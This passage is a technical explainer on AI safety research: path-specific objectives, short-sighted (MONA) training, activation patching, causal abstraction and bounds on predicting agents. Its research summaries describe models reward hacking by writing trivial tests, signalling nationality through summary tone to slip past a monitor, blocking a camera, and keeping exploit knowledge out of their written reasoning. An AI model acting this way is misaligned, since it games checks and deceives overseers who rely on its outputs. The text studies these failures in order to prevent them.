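This is the utility if the agent takes action $a$ but the delicate state develops as it would have after $\bar{a}$. The diagram for this objective has no directed path from the action to the delicate state, so there can be no instrumental control incentive on that state.

The designers need to estimate $Z_{\bar{a}}$, but they usually cannot do this by experiment when effects unfold over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how the delicate state changes naturally, or holding that state at its current value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, because that would reopen the causal route.

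They illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state. The last column of the table subtracts a penalty of 11 for barging, which neither objective contains:

| Agent | Policy | Reward | Reward after penalty |
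|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | Barges, takes short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific objective | Takes long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Usually takes long path | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The calculation holds the person's position fixed, so barging cannot make the short path worth taking, and the agent doesn't barge. If a random action pushes the person into the river, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to the delicate state even though it has no reason to change it. Ordinary reward falls sharply, from 10 to 1, but this is intended because the extra reward came from barging.

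Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where population-based training had favoured recommenders that changed their users' interests. They treated those interests as delicate and users' loyalty as robust, reasoning that a recommender may win loyalty by giving good service. Population-based training still selected which recommenders to copy, but now scored them as if the recommenders had not influenced users' interests.

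Over 100 random seeds, all three ways of estimating those interests reduced the drift in users' interests. Accuracy was about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Since only the scoring had changed, the reduction is good evidence that part of the drift came from selecting recommenders that benefited from changed interests. Much of the remaining drift can be explained without such selection, because users in this simulation always become more interested in whatever they see. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed their interests somewhat.

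### Cutting off rewards from later steps

*MONA* compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a short-sighted training method that removes routes through future rewards, using the same rewards for both in three environments. Under ordinary training, a reward also strengthened the earlier actions that led to it, while short-sighted training used each reward only for the step that earned it. A difference between the resulting policies is therefore evidence that later rewards shaped earlier actions under ordinary training.

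In the first environment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the code earned reward for passing the model's own tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it repeated one test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The short-sighted agent wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten random seeds, it earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

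The second environment combined a change in training with an intervention on the finished policy. A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was

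$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The short-sighted agent scored about 0.4 and the ordinary agent scored higher. Both almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalty. The researchers then changed the nationality in each application but nothing else, including the decision they counted as correct. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the short-sighted agent's hardly changed. The ordinary agent had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The drop in its score showed that the finished policy relied on nationality, and changing the training showed that the reward for the later decision had produced this reliance.

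The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, but a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The intended behaviour is to push in one box. An agent can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated how often each behaviour occurred from data that the original researchers had released. Heath also trained agents with approval from a learned model, whereas the original experiment had calculated approval from a policy known to behave as intended:

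| | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Short-sighted, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Short-sighted, best run with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

If the agent learns the hack because of later rewards, it should learn a longer hack only when training counts rewards from further ahead. The researchers tested this by varying how many steps of reward training counted, in versions of the task where the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. When the agent needed more boxes, training could count more steps of reward before the hack appeared. This is stronger evidence than a single comparison, because making the agent weaker in general would not obviously produce that pattern.

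The source of the approval can also bring back a route that short-sighted training removed. In one version of the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen model and used the reward for that model's decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model, and nationality again affected the decisions. In the diagram, a path now led from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval. *MONA* therefore recommends basing approval on whether an action looks useful to the overseer, rather than on what happens afterwards.

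This restriction limits performance. Approval based on the values of an optimal policy would make short-sighted training optimal too, and approval based on an expert's values would make it at least as good as the expert. But an overseer will not approve a brilliant move that looks like a mistake. The researchers give the example of Move 37, which surprised top players when the program AlphaGo played it in a Go match. Short-sighted training would probably not find such a move. In 2025 the researchers advised against using the method on the systems of the time because they considered it unnecessary for them.

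### When the behaviour disappears for another reason

A behaviour may disappear after a redesign for some reason other than the missing route. Short-sighted training, for example, might have kept the agent from ever trying the hack. To test this, the researchers started short-sighted training in Camera Dropbox from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack and took about as many steps to learn the intended behaviour as it had from scratch. It had already hacked many times, so a lack of exploration cannot explain the change. In the programming task, both the ordinary and the short-sighted agent tried multi-step hacks during training, but only the ordinary agent adopted them.

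The new training may also leave the agent too weak to misbehave. Heath raises this problem for the run with learned approval, in which the agent never hacked but rarely completed the task either. That agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The learned approval was calculated by subtracting the estimated probability of hacking from the estimated probability of intended behaviour, so it could discourage hacking directly. Even if a capable agent behaved well under this approval, that would not show that cutting off later rewards was the reason.

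The test also requires the behaviour to appear under ordinary training. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding their limits in their opening bids, but always returned to bidding up to their limits, as they did under short-sighted training. Coordination would have been profitable, but ordinary training had not made it a stable habit, so removing the incentive to coordinate made no difference.

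### Effects that remain without an incentive

The main objection to removing an incentive is that the agent can still cause the effect. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. The news simulation fails this condition, as the random recommender showed. Stability is usually a matter of degree and is hard to prove, though a single example can prove that a system is unstable.

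Carey defines a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence helps the agent gain utility or is only a side effect. A path-specific objective removes the instrumental incentive but can leave an impact incentive in place. The agent is not instructed to keep the delicate state as it was, and such an instruction would create another problem by giving the agent a reason to control that state.

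Short-sighted training offers no guarantee either, because an agent might take the first step of a long hack for that step's own reward and then find the rest within reach. A decision problem in an appendix of *MONA* also shows that looking further ahead doesn't always increase total reward. An agent that considers only the next reward happens to choose a path with a total of 91, while one that considers the next two rewards chooses a path with a total of −91. We therefore cannot assume that a shorter horizon always reduces behaviour that depends on later rewards.

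A model may also bring a behaviour with it from earlier training. In one experiment with the loan agent, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned reward for discussing nationality openly. The ordinary agent still conveyed nationality only through the tone of the summary. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before reinforcement learning began, and that this shaped what it explored. The reward for the final decision explains why the agent used nationality, but the monitor's penalty does not seem to explain why it did so covertly.

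## Testing routes inside the network

Two policies can behave alike under every manipulation an experimenter tries and still compute their choices differently. In the grass-and-sand maze, one policy might register where the pill is and go there. Another might check whether the pill is in the arm the floor indicates, then go to that arm if it is and to the other arm if it isn't. Both policies reach the pill in all four mazes, so an experimenter can't distinguish them by moving the pill or switching the floor between grass and sand. But on a gravel floor, which indicates neither arm, the second policy couldn't make its comparison, while the first would still go to the pill.

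An experimenter who has only grass and sand can still distinguish the two by intervening on the network's activations, the numbers its units compute as the network turns an observation into an action.

### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. Researchers call the swap an interchange intervention when the copied activations are supposed to represent a particular variable. For the floor, the procedure is as follows:

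1. Choose a base maze, where the pill and the floor both point left, and a source maze, where both point right.
2. Find the activations that represent the floor.
3. Run the network on the source maze and save those activations.
4. Run it on the base maze, but overwrite the floor activations with the saved ones and let the later layers compute as usual.
5. Record which arm the policy chooses, then repeat the test with the activations that represent the pill.

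Suppose that each policy has two internal layers. The first registers the floor and the pill. In the policy that compares the cues, the second layer holds the floor and the result of the comparison. Swapping the floor activations then has these effects:

| | No swap | Floor swapped in first layer | Floor swapped in second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goes straight to the pill** | Left | Left | Left |
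| **Compares the pill with the floor** | Left | Left | Right |
| **Follows the floor** | Left | Right | Right |

In the comparing policy, the floor affects the action along two internal routes. A swap in the first layer changes both the floor and the result of the comparison, and the two changes cancel, as they did when somebody changed the encryption key. The comparison is finished by the second layer, so a swap there changes only the floor and makes the policy choose the wrong arm.

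In a real network, the second step of the procedure is the hard one. A common tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a variable from the network's activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square, the probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate with the agent's activations than with the board alone, so the agent had probably worked out much of this information itself. Bush and colleagues were then able to steer the agent by altering these internal plans.

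That last step is necessary because a network can represent something without using it. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models to play noughts and crosses by reinforcement learning. Their probes could perfectly distinguish legal boards from boards that cannot arise in play, but the models still chose ordinary moves on the impossible boards.

### Causal abstraction

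Interchange interventions can also test a whole diagram of how a network reaches its decision. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind this for neural networks, treating both the diagram and the network as causal models. The diagram is faithful if interventions on its variables have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network.

Let $b$ be the base input and $s$ the source input. Write $A$ for the output that the diagram predicts, $N$ for the network's output, and $Z_X$ for the activations that represent the variable $X$. For every pair of inputs, a faithful diagram satisfies

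$$N\big(b;\; Z_X \leftarrow Z_X(s)\big) = A\big(b;\; X \leftarrow X(s)\big)$$

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested pairs for which this holds. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers who study large networks usually aim for an approximate match. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), a match between the two models does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. For that, the theory requires an alignment, which assigns each variable in the diagram a separate group of variables in the network.

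A network may spread one variable over many units. Researchers then apply an invertible map $\phi$ that turns the activations $h$ into new coordinates. They swap some of these, $u$, keep the rest, $w$, and convert the result back:

$$(u, w) = \phi(h), \qquad h' = \phi^{-1}\big(u(s),\, w(b)\big)$$

Distributed alignment search trains the map so that swaps produce the outputs the diagram predicts. The map is normally limited to rotations of the original coordinates.

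### Patching policies that play games

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of them tracked the position of the cheese.

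They replaced the activations of these channels with activations from another maze and recorded the most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 40% figure need not be near 100% even if the channels track the cheese perfectly, because a new position may call for the same move and the policy often ignores the cheese. Since the action sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place, the channels also carry information other than its position.

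Setting a single activation to a high value often drew the policy towards the corresponding part of the maze. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked best. Mini and colleagues conclude that they did not find all of the network's routes from the cheese to the action.

Nagar and Tan patched a language model with 28 layers, using 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves. When they copied the activations at the answer position from one board's run into the other's, the model's choice switched as follows:

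| | Chose the other board's best move |
|---|---|
| No swap | 10 of 100 |
| Swap at layer 25 | 66 of 100 |
| Swap at layer 25 from an unrelated board | 12 of 100 |

Swaps at layers 13, 17 and 21 left the model's behaviour unchanged. The comparison with unrelated boards shows that the effect depends on what the activations contain, not just on the disruption from swapping them. But the activations at layer 25 may already encode the chosen move, in which case the swap only copies in the other board's answer. The experiment locates the decision but does not show which features of the board led to it.

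A failed swap is weak evidence that a route does not exist. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) patched a 20-billion-parameter model that moved around a grid, using pairs of runs that differed in the position of either the agent or its goal. Swapping one of three layers at a time never changed the action in 456 runs, but swapping all layers at once always did. In all 144 tests where the best action was the same in both runs, the action stayed the same. The model may have carried the information in several layers, so that the unchanged layers made up for a swap in one. Swapping every layer avoids this problem, but it is close to replacing the input and so reveals little about the route.

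Swaps can also create combinations of activations that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this problem across a wide range of intervention methods and proposed an extra training term that keeps the altered activations closer to natural ones. Behavioural tests in unfamiliar situations have the same problem.

### Models trained on a flawed reward

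*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, the study behind the early warning score for reward hacking, also intervened on activations. It trained seven openly available language models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on about 3,200 programming problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, but these tests were incomplete and had known flaws. A complete set of tests, not used in the reward, checked whether the programs worked. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

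The study proposes that this training teaches a model to judge whether a program solves the problem, to predict whether the flawed tests will accept it, and to work out how to exploit the difference. The researchers looked for these three skills in the model's written reasoning, its answers to direct questions about a fixed set of programs, and its activations. Two other language models scored the reasoning and the answers from 0 to 5. In an audit that asked only whether a score was at least 4, human annotators agreed with 92% of the scoring models' judgements.

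In the main 14-billion-parameter model, the skills appeared in the answers at around training steps 27, 47 and 103, and sustained hacking began at about step 164. The written reasoning omitted nearly a third of the knowledge of exploits that the answers revealed, so someone who read only the reasoning would have underestimated how much the model knew about them.

To find each skill in the activations, the researchers recorded the activations just before the model answered a question. They then subtracted the average for low-scoring answers from the average for high-scoring ones:

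$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low}}$$

The resulting direction $v$ distinguished high-scoring answers from others in examples not used to calculate it. Given one high-scoring answer and one other, it ranked the high-scoring one higher with probability 0.86, 0.90 and 0.85 for the three skills, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Directions calculated from shuffled scores did little better than guessing.

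The researchers then removed these directions from the activations while the model worked:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{v^\top h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the activations' entire component along $v$. The strength $\alpha$ was chosen on separate problems before the final test. Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, and adding them raised it.

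Removing the three skill directions lowered hacking more than the three controls did, which removed random directions, directions from shuffled scores, and a direction associated with success at coding. The coding control also addresses the worry that the model hacked less only because it got worse at programming. Removing the coding direction cut accuracy on ordinary programming from 0.61 to 0.44, while removing the three skill directions cut it only to 0.59.

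Besides reducing hacking, removing the directions reduced the number of programs that passed the flawed tests and partly solved the problem, and it increased ordinary failures. The directions therefore seem to help the model fit its programs to the tests, whether or not it cheats, and the study does not present removing them as a remedy without side effects. Removing a direction is also a less specific test than an interchange. It shows that hacking depends on the direction, but not that the direction represents, for example, a prediction that the tests will accept the program.

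Another experiment shows that models with similar behaviour can differ in what they have learned. At about step 180, the researchers switched a copy of the model to a reward based on the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. But when they asked it about a fixed set of hacks, it still showed all three skills for about 73% of them, almost as many as before. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Checking only the hack rate before the second switch would have missed the skills the model had kept. The evidence here came from questioning the model, though, not from its activations.

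### Many explanations of one network

The policy that compares the pill with the floor has to compute whether their values differ. This is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then searched exhaustively for explanations of how it did so.

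They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits, and on average they could interpret the units of each one as logic gates in about 536 ways. They also started with two possible algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations contradict one another about which steps the network performs or where it performs them.

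The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, so networks trained on more tasks may be less ambiguous. But in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

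*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested language models from three families on ordinary questions. It tried every subset of the group of neurons that a researcher would have reported as the explanation, rather than searching the whole network. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

A small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how the ambiguity arises and how an intervention can remove it. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, both copy the input $X$, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1:

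$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

Either unit alone reproduces the network's behaviour, so there are two equally small circuits and we cannot choose between them by simplicity. If we set $A$ to 0 while $X$ is 1, the network's output stays at 1 because of $B$, but the circuit with only $A$ outputs 0. Setting $B$ to 0 rules out the circuit with only $B$ in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both units.

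Extra interventions do not always settle the matter, however. The 159 matches in the XOR network had already passed every interchange test.

### When the map does the work

The ambiguity becomes total if researchers may use any invertible map to find a variable in the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved this under five assumptions:

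1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the same task, there is a map under which the network matches the algorithm perfectly on all interventions whose values come from running actual inputs. Roughly, this is because the activations always identify the input and each output has some activations that produce it, so a sufficiently complicated map can send every swap to activations that give the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

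Sutter and colleagues found such maps even for networks that could not do the task, which was to name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. When the map was flexible, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy for an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. A perfect score is therefore not enough to show that training produced anything like the algorithm.

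The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. In the same experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance. But this restriction assumes that networks represent variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers had found non-linear representations of causal variables in small recurrent networks, but not yet in any pretrained large language model.

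Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a network, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. The combination then passes the interchange test even though the network doesn't use it as a single variable.

The maze gives a simple illustration. Take the policy that goes straight to the pill, and suppose its activations include $f$, which is 1 for a left floor and −1 for a right floor, and $t$, which is 1 when it is about to go left and −1 when it is about to go right. The policy never uses $f$. Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees:

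$$u = \frac{f + t}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w = \frac{t - f}{\sqrt{2}}$$

In agent A's two training mazes, the pill and the floor always agree, so $f$ and $t$ are equal, $u$ tracks the floor perfectly, and $w$ is always 0. If we copy $u$ from a maze with a right floor into a run with a left floor, both $f$ and $t$ become −1 and the policy goes right. The diagram "follow the floor" predicts this result, but the policy ignores the floor and goes right because the swap also changed $t$.

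Testing on new cases helps if they are different enough. In this example, any maze where the pill and floor don't match exposes the error, because the policy goes to the pill. Similarly, in Sutter and colleagues' sentence task, their flexible maps worked on new sentences that used familiar names but failed when the names were new.

A false variable can still pass a test on new examples of the same kind. *Parasite Features* looked for the variable that records whether to carry a one when the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model adds two-digit numbers. Using a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, it found a candidate that controlled the tens digit on new problems. But removing the two dimensions the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. Similar maps could also use the distinction between carrying and not carrying to change the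 answer by amounts other than 10, which are unrelated to carrying. The removal test is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Preferring simpler maps or smaller circuits helps only to a limited extent. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network's behavior.

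Much of the ambiguity doesn't affect predictions about which observations a policy relies on. Two explanations may identify different units as computing XOR, yet both may show that the floor affects the action. The ambiguity matters when only one explanation includes a route from the floor to the action.

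## What can be predicted when the agent's causal model is unknown

Inspecting a network's internals often leaves several possible explanations of how it works, so it may not reveal which causal relationships the agent assumes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much we could predict about an agent from its behaviour alone. They assume that the agent chooses whatever is best according to its own causal model of the world, which we cannot observe.

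This agent learns that something has changed and uses its model to find a new best decision, whereas a fixed policy only reacts to its inputs. The model is a structural causal model that fits the agent's behaviour, and it need not be a separate part of the network. Bellot and colleagues make no claim about how the agent computes its decisions.

### Grounding and the preference gap

Write $P_d(V)$ for the true probabilities of all the variables $V$ in the training environment when the agent takes decision $d$, and $\hat{P}_d(V)$ for the probabilities in the agent's model. The agent is grounded if

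$$\hat{P}_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad \text{for every decision } d$$

A grounded agent is right about the effects of its own decisions in the training environment. Bellot and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption for an agent trained there with reinforcement learning. The agent may still be wrong about the effects of changes that someone else makes.

Suppose that a change $\sigma$ occurs and the agent observes the context $c$. Its preference gap between two decisions is the difference in the utility $Y$ that its model predicts for them:

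$$\Delta_{d > d^*} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[Y \mid do(\sigma, d), c\big] - \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[Y \mid do(\sigma, d^*), c\big]$$

Utility runs from 0 to 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. A positive gap means the agent prefers $d$ to $d^*$. Because we don't know the agent's model, we calculate the smallest gap across all models consistent with the training data. If this smallest gap is positive, the agent will not choose $d^*$. The agent is weakly predictable if we can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if we can rule out all but one. When there are only two decisions, the two properties are the same.

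### Two models of the same patients

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure is recorded as 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't. Patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can observe. The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1.

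The table gives the outcome of treatment 0, then the outcome of treatment 1. The last two columns show two models' predictions for patients on the second drug.

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training | Fixed at 1, first model | Fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
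| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Average** | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | **0.2, 0.8** | **0.8, 0.4** |

Both models match the training data exactly, so a grounded AI could have either. An AI with the first model would give treatment 1 to patients on the second drug, while an AI with the second model would give them treatment 0. Treatment 1 is the only optimal choice in training under both models, so this difference doesn't come from ties between optimal policies. We may therefore be unable to predict an agent's behaviour after the change, even if we could predict its training behaviour perfectly.

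We can find the full range of possible gaps by separating the patients for whom the second drug changes something from those for whom it doesn't. Types 1 and 4 already had a blood pressure of 1, so their outcomes stay the same. They contribute 0.2 to the average for treatment 0 and 0.4 to the average for treatment 1. The other three types make up 0.6 of the patients. Training never shows how they respond with a blood pressure of 1, so each treatment might work for all of them or none:

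$$\text{treatment 0:}\quad 0.2 \;\text{ to }\; 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$$

$$\text{treatment 1:}\quad 0.4 \;\text{ to }\; 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0$$

The worst case for treatment 1 against treatment 0 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which the second model in the table reaches. The worst case for treatment 0 against treatment 1 is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both are negative, so we cannot rule out either treatment. The training data still narrow the range, since without them each gap could be as low as −1.

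### When we can rule out a decision

The same reasoning gives a general test for a change that sets some variables $Z$ to fixed values $z$. For each decision $d$, take the training cases where the agent observes $c$ and $Z$ already has the value $z$. Let $p_d$ be the probability of such a case and $u_d$ the average utility in those cases. Let $w_d$ be the probability that $Z$ has some other value. Bellot and colleagues proved that a grounded agent is weakly predictable in context $c$ if and only if, for some pair of decisions $d$ and $d^*$,

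$$\frac{p_d\,u_d}{p_d + w_d} \;>\; \frac{p_{d^*}\,u_{d^*} + w_{d^*}}{p_{d^*} + w_{d^*}}$$

The first fraction is the lowest utility the agent could expect from $d$, and the second is the highest it could expect from $d^*$. Every term comes from the training data. If no pair passes the test, then for any two decisions we can construct two models that fit the data, one favouring the first decision and the other favouring the second.

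The condition is demanding. Suppose that the agent observes no context and its decision does not affect $Z$. Let $q$ be the proportion of training cases where $Z$ already has the value $z$, and let $a$ and $b$ be the average utilities of $d$ and $d^*$ in those cases. The inequality then reduces to

$$a - b > \frac{1 - q}{q}$$

The left-hand side can't exceed 1, so we can rule out a decision only if the new value was present in more than half of the training cases. In the medical example $q$ is 0.4, so no difference between the treatments would have been large enough. With the same success rates among patients whose blood pressure was 1 (100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0), we could rule out treatment 0 if $q$ were above two thirds.

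Those success rates alone are not enough to answer the question. A patient's type affects both blood pressure and the response to treatment, so observing a blood pressure of 1 is different from setting it to 1.

Data from several environments can tighten the bounds. Suppose that a change will fix both blood pressure and diet, and that only 20% of the original patients already had the values it will set. For each treatment, the agent's expected utility could then lie in a range 0.8 wide. Suppose the agent is also grounded in a trial that fixed everyone's diet at the same value as the change, and that 40% of the patients in the trial had the blood pressure that the change will set. The range shrinks to 0.6. Bellot and colleagues proved that we can calculate a bound for every pair of environments, using one environment for each decision, and keep the most informative bound. Adding an environment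 where part of the change has already happened never makes the bounds looser.

### Changes that nobody has specified

Bellot and colleagues proved that if an agent knows that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, we cannot rule out any decision it might make, whatever the training data. For example, the agent might expect every patient's blood pressure to switch to the other value. The training data contain no information about how any patient would respond at that other value, so they fit a model in which treatment 1 works for everyone and treatment 0 for no one, and also a model in which the reverse is true. The gap between the two treatments' success rates can therefore be anything from −1 to 1.

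Information about the new environment helps. Suppose that the AI moves to an older population where 90% of patients have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% in training, and that both we and the AI know this figure. For patients with a blood pressure of 1, the preference gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is then at least

$$1 - \frac{2 - 0.4 - 0.2}{0.9} \approx -0.55$$

The corresponding bound for treatment 0 over treatment 1 is −1, so we learn nothing in that direction. If the proportion rose to 100%, the formula would give the earlier bounds of −0.4 and −0.8. Passing this test is sufficient but not necessary for an agent to be predictable.

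### Whether the agent considers its decisions fair

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether behaviour reveals an agent's view of its own fairness. Let $z_0$ and $z_1$ be two values of a protected attribute such as gender. For people with the value $z_0$, the counterfactual fairness gap $\Upsilon$ is the utility that the agent's model predicts if their attribute had been $z_1$, minus the utility it predicts for them as they are. An agent considers its decisions fair in this sense if the gap is always zero. Its behaviour implies only that

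$$-\mathbb{E}_{P_d}[Y \mid z_0, c] \;\leq\; \Upsilon(d, c) \;\leq\; 1 - \mathbb{E}_{P_d}[Y \mid z_0, c]$$

If the average utility for this group is 0.7, the gap is between −0.7 and 0.3. We never observe the same person with both values of the attribute, so however much data we have, the range is always exactly 1 wide and always includes zero. We therefore can't conclude that the agent considers a decision unfair, or that it considers the decision even nearly fair. This definition concerns the outcomes the agent expects, whereas the one used for predicted grades concerned the decision itself.

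Other measures are less elusive. The data do restrict an agent's beliefs about direct discrimination, where we change the attribute and hold everything else fixed. They also restrict its beliefs about harm, defined as the chance that a patient would have recovered under a default treatment but doesn't under the one chosen. However, the inequality printed for harm appears to be mistaken. For two treatments that always work, it would put the harm at 1, although neither could hurt anybody. Write $m$ for the chosen treatment's success rate and $m_0$ for the default's. The standard bounds on such a probability are

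$$\max\{0,\; m_0 - m\} \;\leq\; \text{harm} \;\leq\; \min\{m_0,\; 1 - m\}$$

For treatment 1 in the original environment, with treatment 0 as the default, they allow any value from 0 to 0.4. The true value in the table is 0.2, because only type 3 recovers with treatment 0 but not with treatment 1.

### Changing the assumptions

The bounds so far assume that the agent is exactly right about its training environment, pursues the utility we measured, and always picks the best option. Bellot and colleagues relax each assumption in turn. The table shows the lowest possible gaps when the second drug fixes blood pressure at 1:

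| Assumption | Treatment 1 over treatment 0 | Treatment 0 over treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Approximately grounded | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Grounded, with a proxy goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |

In the second row, the agent's probabilities for each treatment can differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, so the agent can misplace up to a tenth of the probability. Bellot and colleagues estimated these figures by sampling random models within that distance, which can miss the extremes. Moving the full tenth in the least favourable direction gives −0.6 and −0.9.

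In the third row, the AI has learned its own idea of health instead of the biomarker its designers measured. We assume only that when the biomarker indicates health, the AI also counts the patient as healthy at least 90% of the time. Treatment 1 produces a healthy biomarker in 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already 1, so its value to the AI is at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The value of treatment 0 could be as high as 1, because the AI might also count patients with an unhealthy biomarker as healthy. The lowest possible gap is therefore 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. If we knew nothing about how the AI's idea of health was related to the biomarker, the gap could be as low as −1.

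An agent might also overlook small differences in utility. If it reliably notices only differences larger than $\lambda$, we can't rule out a decision unless the smallest possible gap exceeds $\lambda$.

Knowing part of the causal diagram has the opposite effect. Suppose the records include a blood test with two results, and that among patients with the same result, nothing else influences both blood pressure and recovery. The patients whose blood pressure was already 1 are split evenly between the two results. Treatment 1 works for all of them, while treatment 0 works for 30% of those with the first result and 70% of those with the second. This limits how the remaining patients can respond. Once we set their blood pressure to 1, their recovery rates must match those of the patients with the same test result whose blood pressure was already 1.

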